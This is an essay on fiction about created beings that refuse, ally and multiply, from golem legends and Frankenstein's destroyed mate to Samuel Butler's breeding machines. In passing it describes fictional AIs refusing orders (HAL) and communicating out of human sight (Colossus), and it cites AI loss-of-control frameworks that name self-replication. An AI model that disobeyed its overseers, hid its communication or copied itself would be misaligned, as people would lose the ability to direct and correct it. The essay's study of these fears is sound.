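# The fear that created beings will refuse, unite and multiply, in science fiction since Frankenstein

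## The three fears and the legends before 1818

In science fiction since Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), much of the fear of artificial beings consists of three fears: that they will refuse their maker's purpose, that they will unite with others of their kind, and that they will multiply. Isaac Asimov, the American writer of robot stories, called the general dread that a robot will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex". The term does not distinguish between the three fears, though a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, someone who builds perfectly obedient machines can still end up with far too many of them.

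### Refusal, alliance and multiplication

A created being is a character with a mind, made by people from flesh, metal or software. Refusal means that it rejects the purpose or orders its makers gave it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, refuses to open the doors to let an astronaut back in. HAL acts without allies or copies of itself.

Alliance means that created beings act together, or side with one another against their makers. It can begin before any of them disobeys. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American and Soviet defence computers start exchanging messages in a language no human can follow, over a link that both governments agreed to open.

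Multiplication is an increase in number by birth, building or copying. In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, metal crabs multiply without refusing or uniting. They build more crabs, just as their inventor planned, and then tear each other apart for the metal.

Most stories mix the three fears, and refusal is probably the hardest to keep out. Kanta Dihal, who has studied stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, gives a reason in a lecture outline: imagined machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those same qualities leave them free to choose otherwise. A servant who understands a household well enough to run it can also think an order foolish. The argument applies less to multiplication, since a thing can copy itself without judgement.

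An AI system's controllability is how far people can direct, correct and stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes the danger as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists self-replication among the possible causes. The glossary in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) distinguishes control, which is monitoring a finished system and intervening when needed, from alignment, which is making or modifying the system so that it has the intended behaviour, goals and values.

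### The golem

The oldest stories of artificial servants contain little fear of them. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak, and who serve him faithfully. In other Greek legends he makes Talos, a bronze giant who patrols the shores of Crete and throws stones at pirates. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces this early history and describes the stories becoming darker in medieval Europe. The scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste were rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. Stories about the head end in mishap and its destruction, sometimes by a terrified layperson.

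The golem of Jewish legend went through a similar change. A golem is a figure of clay or mud that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. The Talmud has an early story about a similar being, in which nobody is afraid. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rav Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust.

By the seventeenth century people were telling a more alarming story about Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, a sixteenth-century Polish healer. Christoph Arnold, a Christian author, wrote it down in a letter of 1674. The rabbi makes a golem to do the housework and writes *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. Rubbing out the first letter would leave *met*, "dead", and stop the golem, but it keeps growing, and by the time the rabbi wants to stop it he can no longer reach its forehead. So he orders the golem to take off its boots. When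 it bends down he erases the letter, and the clay falls on him and crushes him.

This golem has no allies and obeys the rabbi to the end, even though obeying kills it. The trouble is that it grows. This is not quite multiplication, since there is still only one golem, but it harms the rabbi's position in the same way, because the golem gets harder to stop every day he waits. The means of stopping it still works, but it is too high up for him to reach.

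Other tellers changed the details. In the version that Rabbi Jacob Emden learned from his father and recorded in 1748, the rabbi who made the golem fears that it will destroy the universe, and he escapes with a scarred face. Jakob Grimm printed a short account in 1808 in which the owners never let the golem leave the house alone, and rub out the letter once it has grown stronger than everyone in the house. Grimm's householders can both confine the golem and shut it down, and they shut it down out of fear, before it has done any harm.

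In the golem legend that most people now know, Judah Loew, a rabbi in late sixteenth-century Prague, makes a golem to defend the ghetto against attack. He animates it with a *shem*, a slip of paper bearing the name of God, and removes the slip every Friday evening so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. In some tellings he manages to remove the slip in front of the synagogue, the golem falls to pieces, and he stores the remains in the attic.

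EBSCO's *Golem (Jewish folklore)* gives several versions of what goes wrong in Prague. In one, the golem goes on a rampage after a rejection. In another, it grows less obedient each time Loew uses it, and he is too proud to notice. In a third, the golem always obeys but follows its orders to the letter, so the rabbi's careless wording causes the damage. The growing disobedience is plainly refusal, while the literal obedience is closer to how the mathematician Norbert Wiener later used the legend in writing about machines.

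These Prague stories are much younger than their setting. Loew never mentions a golem in his writings, nor does a 1718 biography of him, and historians know of no Hebrew book from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century that credits him with one. The early printed versions are in German and date from the 1830s and 1840s. Much of the familiar detail comes from a book that Rabbi Yudel Rosenberg published in 1909. He presented it as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, but scholars generally regard it as a hoax. On the printed evidence, the Prague legend came after *Frankenstein*, so it can't simply be treated as an ancient source for the novel. The Chełm story was in circulation well before 1818, but that doesn't establish whether Shelley knew it.

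### The sorcerer's apprentice

Actual multiplication appears in Goethe's comic poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), known in English as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". A young man tries out his master's magic while the sorcerer is away. He orders a broom to stand on two legs, gives it a head, and sends it to the river to fetch water for a bath. The broom soon fills the tub and every basin, but the apprentice finds that he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom.

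The apprentice shouts at the broom to stand still. He calls it a creature from hell, complains that it will not listen, and sees spite in its face. Finally he splits it with a hatchet and thinks for a moment that he can breathe freely. But both halves get up, each now a servant, and run for more water. The hall and the steps are flooding when the master comes home and sends the brooms back into the corner.

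The apprentice takes all this for refusal, but he may be wrong. Everything the broom does fits a simpler explanation, that it is carrying out the only order it properly received, which a single word can cancel. The two halves do the same work, but they do not plot anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to set goals and get them, and argues that people can lose some of that ability to AI far short of superintelligence. By that definition the apprentice has lost control of the broom even though it has only done its job, because he got the goal he set and now cannot set another.

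The poem is useful for thinking about numbers because the axe, which would stop an ordinary servant, produces a second one and doubles the rate at which the water comes in. The idea that trying to stop a servant might multiply it goes back at least to Lucian of Samosata, a second-century satirist who wrote in Greek and told the story with a pestle instead of a broom. The multiplication is limited, though, because the brooms increase only when somebody chops them. If every piece could be split again, ten rounds of chopping would give 1,024 brooms, but the apprentice could halt the increase by putting the axe down. He could not stop a self-reproducing machine that way, because it can build a working copy of itself together with the instructions for building the next.

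The poem also ends happily because the master knows the word that stops the brooms, a remedy that many later stories drop. The brooms can be controlled, but the wrong person was in charge of them. The Chełm legend is bleaker, since the rabbi is the expert and the golem kills him anyway. Victor Frankenstein, whose creature will ask him for a mate, has no old master to call on.

### Hopes and fears in 300 works

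For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), the philosopher Stephen Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted their findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain how each hope can turn into its paired fear.

| Hope | Fear | How one becomes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer life | Inhumanity | In stretching out life, a person loses their identity and becomes more machine than human |
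| Ease: freedom from work | Obsolescence | Being free of work becomes being out of work |
| Gratification: machines that satisfy desires | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | The power that a people gained through AI turns on them |

Cave and Dihal argue that control determines which side of each pair people face. Work is the clearest example. The same machine can bring ease to someone who chooses which chores to hand over and obsolescence to someone whose employer makes that choice. With immortality, the issue is whether people still control what they are becoming, and with gratification, whether they could return to human company if they wanted to. Dominance lasts as long as people can control their weapons. The Royal Society's workshops on AI stories reached much the same conclusion, that whether people see the technology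 as good or bad depends largely on whether they feel in control. In one analysis presented there, of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI.

Dominance and uprising are the pair closest to the golem of Prague, a defender that becomes a danger to the people it defends. Uprising is a broad category, though. When Cave and colleagues asked the British public about it, they used the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't specify whether the computers disobey, whether they work together or how many there are. HAL alone on a spaceship and a worldwide revolt of robots would both count.

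The scheme has no category for multiplication. Dneprov's crabs could go under dominance, because their inventor means them as a weapon, or under uprising, because they end up killing him, but neither label records that the trouble came from their copying themselves. The omission is understandable, since Cave and Dihal sorted works by what people hope for or dread, and multiplication is more often a way of reaching a dreaded outcome than the outcome itself. But the scheme cannot separate revolts according to whether the rebels can replace their dead, and the plots of some of the best stories depend on that difference. The European code, whose drafters were listing causes, does have an entry for self-replication.

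### The seven cases

The seven cases that follow were chosen because each changes how at least one of the three fears works. Shelley imagines created beings multiplying by birth. Samuel Butler, the English novelist, describes machines that breed with human help. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has a class of workers who can revolt but cannot reproduce. Asimov and Jack Williamson write about machines built to obey, and show that obedience causes new problems. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, and Philip K. Dick, Dneprov and Stanisław Lem wrote stories about self-copying machines. HAL, Colossus and the AIs of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) are computers that disobey or combine. For the replicants of the *Blade Runner* films and the android Data of *Star Trek*, reproduction becomes part of a claim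 to rights. *The Terminator* (1984) is left out despite its fame because its machines rise up much as Čapek's robots had.

Nearly all of these works are European or American. Cave and Dihal's categories are similarly limited because they come from Western stories in English, and Cave and colleagues point out that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about the idea of AI as a friend. The pattern that runs from Shelley to *Blade Runner 2049* (2017) may therefore be specific to a few literatures, and we would need to study stories from other literatures to find out how far it extends.

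## Frankenstein: the request for a mate

In the 1818 text of Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, builds a huge man, brings him to life and abandons him. Victor never gives the creature a task to refuse, though the creature does ignore his shouted orders to go away. While building the creature, Victor had looked forward to a new species that would bless him as its maker. By the third volume, the thought of that species frightens him so much that he tears apart the half-finished female who might have been its mother.

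By the time the creature asks for a mate, people have repeatedly rejected him and he has caused two deaths. He learns to speak by watching a poor family, the De Laceys, through a chink in their cottage wall, but they flee the cottage in horror after seeing him. He pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and a man shoots him. Near Geneva he seizes Victor's young brother William, thinking that a child might be too young to hate his looks, and strangles him on learning that the boy is a Frankenstein. He then takes a portrait William was wearing and plants it on Justine Moritz, a servant of the family, who is executed for the murder.

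### The creature's argument

Victor meets the creature on a glacier above Chamonix, tries to attack him, and then listens to him for most of the day. The creature wants a female as hideous as he is, because humans can't bear the sight of him and he thinks a female with the same defects would have no reason to turn him away. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he says, and he promises that happiness will make him good again.

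He also thinks Victor owes him a mate. Victor gave him life and then left him to the scorn of everyone he met, so Victor should give him some of the happiness that other people won't. The creature offers to be "mild and docile" towards his maker if Victor does his part, whereas the golem of Chełm obeyed without asking for anything.

The creature says that he and his mate would do no harm because they would go to "the vast wilds of South America", sleep on dried leaves and live on acorns and berries. He promises that no human being would ever see them again. He also threatens to kill the rest of Victor's friends if Victor refuses.

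The events of the novel fit only part of the creature's argument. His rescue of the girl and the months he spent admiring the De Laceys support his claim that he started out kind. William's death counts against the idea that he only needs company, since he had just decided to make the boy his companion and killed him on learning that he was a Frankenstein. His claim that he can live on acorns and berries is doubtful too. One of his first good meals is a shepherd's bread, cheese and milk, and he finds the roasted scraps that travellers leave behind much tastier than berries. Late in the novel he robs a cottage of its winter food.

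Readers get the creature's words third-hand. Victor repeats them to Robert Walton, an Arctic explorer, and then corrects Walton's notes, especially the conversations with the creature. But Victor hates the creature by then and could easily have made him sound worse, so the speech is probably fair to him.

Victor's first objections, made on the glacier, are all about the two creatures joining forces, and neither he nor the creature mentions children. Victor fears that the pair might lay the world waste together. He says the creature longs for human sympathy and so won't stay in exile, and that when the creature comes back and people reject him again, he will have a companion to help him take revenge. Victor adds that the creature's offer to go into exile might be a trick.

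Victor gives in anyway. He pities the creature and concludes that justice to both the creature and other people requires him to agree. He is also afraid, and admits that he considered the creature's power and threats, since it would be useless to fight someone who can live in ice caves. He makes the creature swear to leave Europe, and every other place near people, for ever, though nothing except the oath would hold the creature to this.

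### Victor's reasons for destroying her

Victor puts the work off for months. He goes to England to consult scientists whose discoveries he needs, and half hopes that some accident will kill the creature in the meantime. He finally sets up his laboratory in a hut on one of the remotest Orkney islands, which has five inhabitants. One evening, with his work on the female well advanced, he stops for lack of light and begins to think about what he is doing.

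Victor's first objection is that he doesn't know what the female creature's character will be. She might become "ten thousand times more malignant than her mate" and enjoy murder for its own sake. Parents don't know their children's characters in advance either, but a child isn't strong enough to overpower the household. Still, Victor has made one such being before, and if the creature's story is true, he began well and Victor's desertion helped to ruin him. This suggests that Victor should stay with the second creature and bring her up, but he doesn't consider it. His worry is a good reason not to make her and then abandon her, but a weaker reason not to make her and take responsibility for her.

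Victor also worries that the creature has sworn to go into exile but his mate has not. She will probably be "a thinking and reasoning animal" and might not accept an agreement made before she existed. This is the best of Victor's reasons, because nobody can make a promise for a person who doesn't exist yet. Shelley puts a similar thought on the title page, in a quotation from Milton's *Paradise Lost* where Adam complains that he never asked his maker to make him. Victor's fear here is of refusal, since the mate would be made for one purpose and might reject it. But he considers only the bad uses of her freedom. She could also refuse to help with a murder, or talk the creature out of one.

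Then Victor wonders whether the two would like each other. The creature loathes his own ugliness and may loathe it more in a female, while she may prefer the looks of human men and leave him. He would then be alone again, with a new insult to avenge. The creature overlooks this possibility because he assumes that someone as deformed as himself couldn't reject him. The risk is mostly his own to take, though other people would suffer if he reacted badly to the rejection. This worry also fits poorly with Victor's next reason, because a couple who can't stand each other are unlikely to found a race. Victor is listing separate ways for things to go wrong, and he shouldn't add them up as if they could all happen together.

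Victor's last reason for refusing is the children the pair would have. Even if the pair did go to South America, "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", and they might threaten the existence of humanity. Victor asks whether he has any right to take that risk for his own peace. The harm would be so large and so hard to undo that even a modest chance of it might outweigh the safety of one family.

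Victor repeats the defence on his deathbed. He tells Walton that he had a duty to make the creature happy, but a greater duty to his fellow humans, because more happiness and misery were at stake. Shelley dedicated the novel to her father, the philosopher William Godwin, and Victor's reasoning is close to Godwin's. In *Political Justice* (1793), Godwin had argued that a rescuer who can save only one of two people from a fire should choose the one who does more good for humanity, even if the other is his own mother. Shelley may not have agreed with Victor, since the novel's preface warns readers not to assume that its hero's opinions are the author's own.

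Victor's argument is weakest where he calls the creature's future children "devils". He has no evidence that wickedness is hereditary, and the children would have parents who weren't disgusted by them, which the creature never had. But even decent children could become too numerous, so the argument still holds if Victor fears them as rivals, though he doesn't put it that way.

Victor might have been able to make the mate infertile, since he is assembling her himself. The creature asks for sympathy and companionship and never mentions children. Victor doesn't raise the possibility, and Shelley doesn't indicate whether he would know how to do it. If he could, his fear about children would mostly disappear and the other three would remain, so the objection seriously weakens the argument he considers most important.

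Destroying the mate doesn't entirely prevent multiplication, because someone could still manufacture more created beings. Victor seems well aware of this. When Walton asks how he made the creature, Victor refuses to say and asks whether Walton also wants to create an enemy for the world. At the end of the novel, the creature plans to burn his own body so that nobody can learn from the remains how to make another like him.

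Victor then looks up, sees the creature grinning at the window, and tears the female apart in a passion. He settles only afterwards on the view that making her would have been monstrously selfish, and then admits to banishing every thought that might lead him to a different conclusion. He may be right, but he has stopped checking, and he has consulted nobody about a decision that he believes concerns the whole human race.

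### After the broken promise

A few hours later the creature walks into the hut, calls Victor a slave and says, "You are my creator, but I am your master;—obey!" The claim is partly true. Victor has already described himself as the slave of his creature, and for months he has planned his travels, his work and his wedding around what the creature wants.

The creature can frighten Victor and kill people, but he can't build a female himself, and no threat can force Victor to build one, let alone build her well. Once Victor refuses for good, the creature has nothing left to bargain for and promises revenge instead: "I shall be with you on your wedding-night."

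The creature soon strangles Henry Clerval, Victor's closest friend, and leaves the body on the Irish coast. Victor's boat drifts ashore nearby, and he spends three months in prison before a grand jury rejects the charge. Back in Geneva he marries Elizabeth, the cousin he grew up with. He has assumed all along that the wedding-night threat is against himself, so he arms himself with pistols and sends her to bed alone while he searches the inn. He has failed to foresee that the creature would kill her in revenge for the mate Victor destroyed, and it does so that night. Victor's father dies of grief within days.

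Victor then chases the creature across Russia and onto the Arctic ice. The creature helps Victor follow him by carving messages on trees and stones, and leaves him a dead hare to eat. In one message, the creature says that his power is complete as long as Victor lives. Victor dies on Walton's ship. Standing over the body, the creature says he was "the slave, not the master" of an impulse he hated, which seems to undercut his earlier boast. He says that even Satan had companions, and leaves to burn himself on a funeral pyre.

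Two people had died before Victor made his promise, and breaking it leads to four more deaths, including his father's and his own. This doesn't prove that he should have kept it, because Shelley doesn't show what would have happened if he had. Breaking the promise does seem worse than a plain refusal on the glacier would have been, since the creature had months of hope and then saw Victor destroy the female in front of him.

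### Dominy and Yeakel's model

In 2016 the anthropologist Nathaniel Dominy and the ecologist Justin Yeakel tried to work out what would have followed if Victor had kept his word. They used the Lotka–Volterra competition model, a pair of equations that biologists also use to study invasive species. With H for the number of humans and C for the number of creatures, the equations are:

- rate of change of H = r × H × (1 − (H + aC) / K)
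- rate of change of C = s × C × (1 − (C + bH) / L)

The letters r and s are the rates at which the human and creature populations would grow with unlimited room, and K and L are the largest numbers of each that the land could support. The letter a is the number of humans who would take up as much of the humans' food and space as one creature does, and b is the number of creatures that would take up as much of the creatures' food and space as one human does.

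Suppose, using invented numbers, that a continent can support 100 million humans or 100 million creatures, that each creature takes up the places of 1.2 humans (a), and that each human takes up the places of 0.8 creatures (b). A continent full of humans still has room for 20 million creatures, so a newly arrived pair can multiply at a fifth of its full rate. A continent full of creatures has no room for humans, because the creatures take up the places of 120 million, and any humans there gradually die out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Dartmouth's *New Horrors in Frankenstein* (2016) notes that they didn't formally define it until the 1930s.

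Dominy and Yeakel estimated the human populations of Europe and South America in 1816 and took the creatures' traits from the novel. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they set the creatures' overall growth rate at 1.5 times that of humans, partly because the creature recovers from a gunshot wound. At that rate, humans die out in 4,188 years. Collins gives the date as 6006 in *Victor Frankenstein*, which is 4,188 years after 1818.

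Journalists disagree about what would happen if the creatures stayed in Europe. The Christian Science Monitor's *A female Frankenstein would lead to humanity's extinction, say scientists* reports that Europe's humans would probably be numerous enough to hold them off, and that the real danger is South America. Smithsonian Magazine and Collins report that humans would go extinct in 4,188 years if the creatures stayed in Europe, and sooner if they went to South America. The paper's own wording, which Collins quotes, confirms the second account. Creatures who began in South America would fill it, spread back to Europe "and drive humans to extinction faster" than if they had stayed in Europe. Dartmouth gives "as little as 4,000 years" for this worst case.

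In the model, which uses invented numbers, the first pair's population grows at a fifth of its full rate in a crowded Europe, but can grow at nearly the full rate from the start in a thinly populated region. The exile that the creature offers as a safeguard therefore helps his descendants multiply faster. Yeakel makes the same point about the offer in UC Merced's *The Real Horror of ‘Frankenstein’*.

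In the example, the creatures win at any growth rate above zero, and a higher rate, such as 1.5, only makes them win sooner. The winner depends on the values of a and b and the room available to each side. Collins reports that the researchers assumed the creatures would harm humans more than humans harmed them. The evidence for these superhuman traits is a few lines of fiction. For instance, the creature's gunshot wound takes "some weeks" to heal, but many humans have also recovered from being shot in the shoulder.

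Marc Cadotte, an ecologist at the University of Toronto, raised other problems in The Christian Science Monitor. Beings assembled from corpses might not be able to breed. Humans and creatures would probably kill each other as well as compete for food, and the number of people that land can support has changed enormously in 200 years. Yeakel reran the calculation for a modern pair who escape to Manaus, in Brazil, assuming the Amazon basin could support 10 million people, and got about 4,460 years. That answers only part of the objection, since farming and medicine will presumably keep changing over that time. Inverse objected that both Victor and the model assume the female would mate with the creature. The model does assume this, but Victor had worried that she wouldn't.

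The calculation shows that Victor's reasoning is mostly coherent, since a population of creatures could threaten humans even if it were small, distant and peaceful. It doesn't show that he chose well. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy's new paper*, calls his decision prudent because it averted human extinction, but the model compares only a fertile pair with no pair. It omits the option of making an infertile female, as well as the murders of Clerval and Elizabeth that followed his decision.

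People in the circle of Shelley's father, William Godwin, were arguing about population and food before she wrote *Frankenstein*. Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly as an answer to Godwin, and its central claim is that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Victor's fear that the creatures would multiply is therefore not good evidence that Shelley was a century ahead of ecology, as Dominy and Yeakel suggest. Yeakel's other description of her, as someone who combined and repackaged existing scientific debates, is more convincing.

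### Rival readings

Many people read *Frankenstein* as a warning about scientists who go too far. Shelley encouraged this reading in her introduction to the revised 1831 edition, where she calls it frightful for a human to imitate the Creator's work. On this view, Victor stops in time only once, in Orkney. The novel's ending is less clear. Victor tells Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, but immediately asks why he is saying this, since "another may succeed". Editors at Marymount University observe in their notes to *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* that Victor's own hubris is to blame in the 1818 edition, whereas in the 1831 edition he is at the mercy of fate or chance.

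Other readers blame what Victor does after his experiment succeeds. Percy Shelley, Mary's husband, wrote in a review published in 1832, "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." In the 1970s, the critic Ellen Moers connected the novel to Mary Shelley's experience of birth and loss, and read Victor's flight as a parent's horror at a newborn. If Victor's crime is neglect, the request for a mate is his chance to make amends, and he abandons the creature a second time when he destroys the mate. Victor partly accepts this view, since on the glacier he feels for the first time that a maker has duties. The reading explains the creature's violence well, but it leaves open whether kindness would still have worked after William's death.

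Anne Mellor, in *Mary Shelley: Her Life, Her Fiction, Her Monsters* (1988), argues that Victor tries to take reproduction away from women. He makes a child without a mother, and when he has to make a woman, he can't bear the thought of her independence. His reasons fit this argument very well. He fears she might reject the agreement, leave her mate, choose a human man or have children, all things a woman might do with her own will or body. Mellor's reading also suggests why he never thinks of making her infertile, since she would still be free to do everything else. It explains his fear of human extinction less well, because that would be a serious worry whatever he felt about women, even though he expresses it with so much disgust.

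A fourth group of critics reads the creature through race and slavery. The historian H. L. Malchow argued in 1993 that the creature's size, strength and dangerous passions match the way British writers of the time described Black people, whether or not Shelley intended the likeness. Parts of the text support this reading. Walton, describing the two travellers he has seen on the ice, writes that the creature seemed to be a "savage inhabitant of some undiscovered island", and contrasts him with Victor, a European. The phrase "race of devils" is ugly in this light, and the words "master" and "slave" shift repeatedly between Victor and the creature.

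The creature proposes to settle with his mate in South America, which he calls wild and Victor calls a desert, although millions of people lived there. He seems to have forgotten America's original inhabitants, though he wept for them earlier in the novel when he heard about the European discovery of the continent.

### Canning's speech

On 16 March 1824, a few years after the novel appeared, the British foreign secretary, George Canning, used it in the House of Commons to defend the government's refusal to free the enslaved people of the West Indies at once. The government had accepted emancipation as a distant aim but wanted to improve conditions first. Thousands of enslaved people had risen in the colony of Demerara less than a year earlier, and people still feared another revolt.

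Canning claimed that an enslaved man had the body of an adult and "the intellect only of a child". He said that freeing such a man suddenly would be like raising up the creature in a recent romance, which he didn't name but was clearly *Frankenstein*. The creature has "the thews and sinews of a giant" but no sense of right and wrong, and his maker recoils from him too late.

Canning badly misdescribed the creature. Shelley's creature reads Milton and Plutarch, argues about justice better than Victor does and feels intense remorse. Canning's version is closer to the mute monster of Richard Brinsley Peake's play *Presumption*, a hit in London in the summer of 1823. The comparison also leaves out everything Victor did. An opponent could have answered Canning from the same novel by citing the creature's claim that misery made him violent and that decent treatment would make him good again. The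 comparison also gave slaveholders a maker's authority that they didn't have, since they hadn't created the people they enslaved.

Canning was using the fear that people whom the law treated as property would refuse to obey. The claim that they could not yet manage freedom made delay sound prudent, just as Victor's ignorance of the female's character makes destroying her sound prudent. But Victor was deciding whether to make someone, while Canning was deciding how long to keep living people in slavery.

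The literary historian Chris Baldick, in *In Frankenstein's Shadow* (1987), follows this kind of borrowing through the nineteenth century. He observes that the popular story had shrunk to two events: a man makes a living being out of corpses, and it turns on him and runs amok. Writers then applied it to crowds, revolutions and the industrial working class. In Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Mary Barton* (1848), the narrator compares the uneducated poor to "Frankenstein", gives that name to the monster instead of the maker, and says that the monster had no knowledge of good and evil. The two-event version leaves out the creature's request for a mate and Frankenstein's promise to make one. It therefore omits the reasons for the revolt, which made it useful to anyone who wanted to frighten people about a revolt.

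### The mate on film

The female creature, who never comes to life in Shelley's novel, does so in James Whale's film *Bride of Frankenstein* (1935). Dr Pretorius, an older scientist, wants the pair to found a man-made race and quotes the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. He and the monster force Henry Frankenstein, as the film calls Victor, to help build her. Nobody asks her what she wants, and when she wakes and sees the monster, she screams. Victor's third worry, that the female would reject her mate, has come true, so his fourth, that the pair would have children, no longer matters. The monster lets Henry and his wife escape, then blows up the laboratory with himself, Pretorius and the bride inside, only minutes after she came to life.

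In Guillermo del Toro's *Frankenstein* (2025), Victor refuses the request outright, so he never promises a mate and then destroys her, as he does in the novel. The creature's plea is much stronger here because he heals from every wound and cannot die, and so faces being alone for ever. Elizabeth, who is engaged to Victor's brother, is the one person who comes close to being the creature's companion, but Victor fatally shoots her when he fires at the creature. In the novel the creature kills Elizabeth in revenge for the destruction of his mate, so del Toro moves the guilt for her death from the creature to Victor. The two reconcile before Victor dies, and the creature goes on living.

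Maggie Gyllenhaal's *The Bride!* (2026) is mainly about the mate. The lonely monster comes to Chicago in the 1930s and asks a scientist, Dr Euphronious, for a companion, and they revive a murdered young woman. She becomes his lover and fellow outlaw, but she inspires a radical movement that neither he nor Euphronious had planned. She fulfils both of Victor's fears about a female creature, that she would have a mind of her own and that there would soon be more like her, although she has no child.

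## Samuel Butler: machines that breed with human help

Samuel Butler imagined machines that breed with the help of everyone who designs, buys or repairs them. No single maker could stop them from multiplying, whereas Victor Frankenstein could prevent a race of created beings by refusing to make one female. Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, first published the idea in a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a longer version of the argument persuades a country to destroy its machines.

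### The letter of 1863

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* applies the theory of evolution to machinery. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler understood it well. Darwin recommended to a magazine a dialogue about his theory that Butler had published anonymously in a New Zealand paper, praising it as clear and accurate. Darwin's letter appears in the editor's notes to Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

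In Darwin's theory, the organisms best suited to their surroundings tend to live longer and leave more young. Butler suggests that machines are selected in a similar way, because people make more of the machines that serve them well and stop making the others. He thinks the watch may therefore replace the clock one day. Machines also change much faster than animals and plants, which have barely altered in the time it took machines to go from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

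Butler predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off. The machines will treat us kindly because they will need us to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. As evidence, he points to how kindly we treat our livestock and says that our eating meat has made animals happier, a joke that should make a reader doubt the promised kindness.

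Butler is inconsistent about how long the machines will need us. He first says that humans will always deliver the machines' young. A few sentences later he allows that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own, since people would like them to. Machines that could reproduce without us would lose one of their main reasons for being kind to us.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler says that if people find this impossible, it proves their servitude has begun. This conclusion is hasty, because people who won't smash their ploughs may simply think the ploughs are worth having.

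### The treatise in *Erewhon*

The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range into a hidden country, where people are horrified by his watch. He learns why from a treatise by an Erewhonian philosopher, which fills three chapters of the novel. The first, *The Book of the Machines*, opens by arguing that machines could become more conscious, even though they have little consciousness now. The philosopher writes that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have thought that nothing conscious could come of it.

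Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that this abandons the scientific assumption that nature always works the same way. The objection seems unfair, because the philosopher only needs matter to form new arrangements under the same laws, as it did when life evolved. A bigger weakness is that he shows only that conscious machines are possible, then writes as if they were coming.

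As evidence that they are coming, he points to how fast machines have developed. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and asks the reader to look at what machines have achieved in the last thousand. He admits that even the most advanced existing machines are harmless in themselves, but he fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". Rapid progress so far doesn't show that the pace will last, but it is a reason to decide early, while people can still stop it.

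The philosopher then argues against a sharp line between machines and living things. An eggshell holds an egg just as an egg-cup does, so if the cup is a device, the shell is one too. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. If this counts as a low form of consciousness, an engine may have some as well. If it is merely mechanical, then conscious people descend from merely mechanical things, and conscious machines might do the same. This makes the boundary gradual, but a simple device is still very different from an animal.

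In the second chapter, *The Machines*, the philosopher argues that machines could have a reproductive system, even though nobody has ever seen two steam engines produce a third. Red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system. People could be part of the machines' system in the same way, building engines for their own reasons and thinking as little about the future of engines as the bee thinks about clover.

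Some Erewhonians object that machines don't reproduce their own kind. Machinery can make a thimble, but no thimble has made another. The philosopher replies that butterflies lay eggs rather than butterflies, and that most ants and bees never breed at all. He expects a few classes of machine to do the breeding for the rest. He adds that a steam engine is really "a city or society", and that each of its parts comes from machines that make only that part. This describes industry well, since industry can reproduce as a whole although no single engine can.

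Butler's comparison with clover fails because a clover seed contains the instructions for growing into clover, and the bee only carries pollen. The instructions for a steam engine are in engineers' heads and drawings, so people supply the instructions as well as helping the machine reproduce. Butler's machines therefore depend on people far more than clover depends on bees. That would change only if a machine could carry its own instructions, which John von Neumann later showed to be possible in theory.

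### Losing control without a revolt

The philosopher's argument does not require the machines to conspire, although his line "they serve that they may rule" sounds as if they do. Clover, likewise, does not have to trick the bees that pollinate it. Competition between people is enough, because anyone who keeps an inferior machine falls behind a rival who buys a better one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town has ten mill owners and that a new engine earns its owner an extra £10 a week. Each engine also makes the whole town more dependent on coal and engineers, which eventually costs every owner £2 a week. Buying an engine leaves an owner £8 better off, whatever the others do, so all ten buy one. Each then gains £10 and loses £20, which leaves them all £10 a week poorer than if nobody had bought an engine. An owner who alone refused would do even worse, losing £18 a week because of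 the other nine engines.

The philosopher hardly tries to measure any such burden from real machines. He is more convincing on why machines become harder to give up. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without any more food. He also claims that humanity would die out in six weeks without machines, but to get that figure he takes away every knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with the knowledge of how to make them. This shows that people need tools, but gives no reason to fear steam engines in particular.

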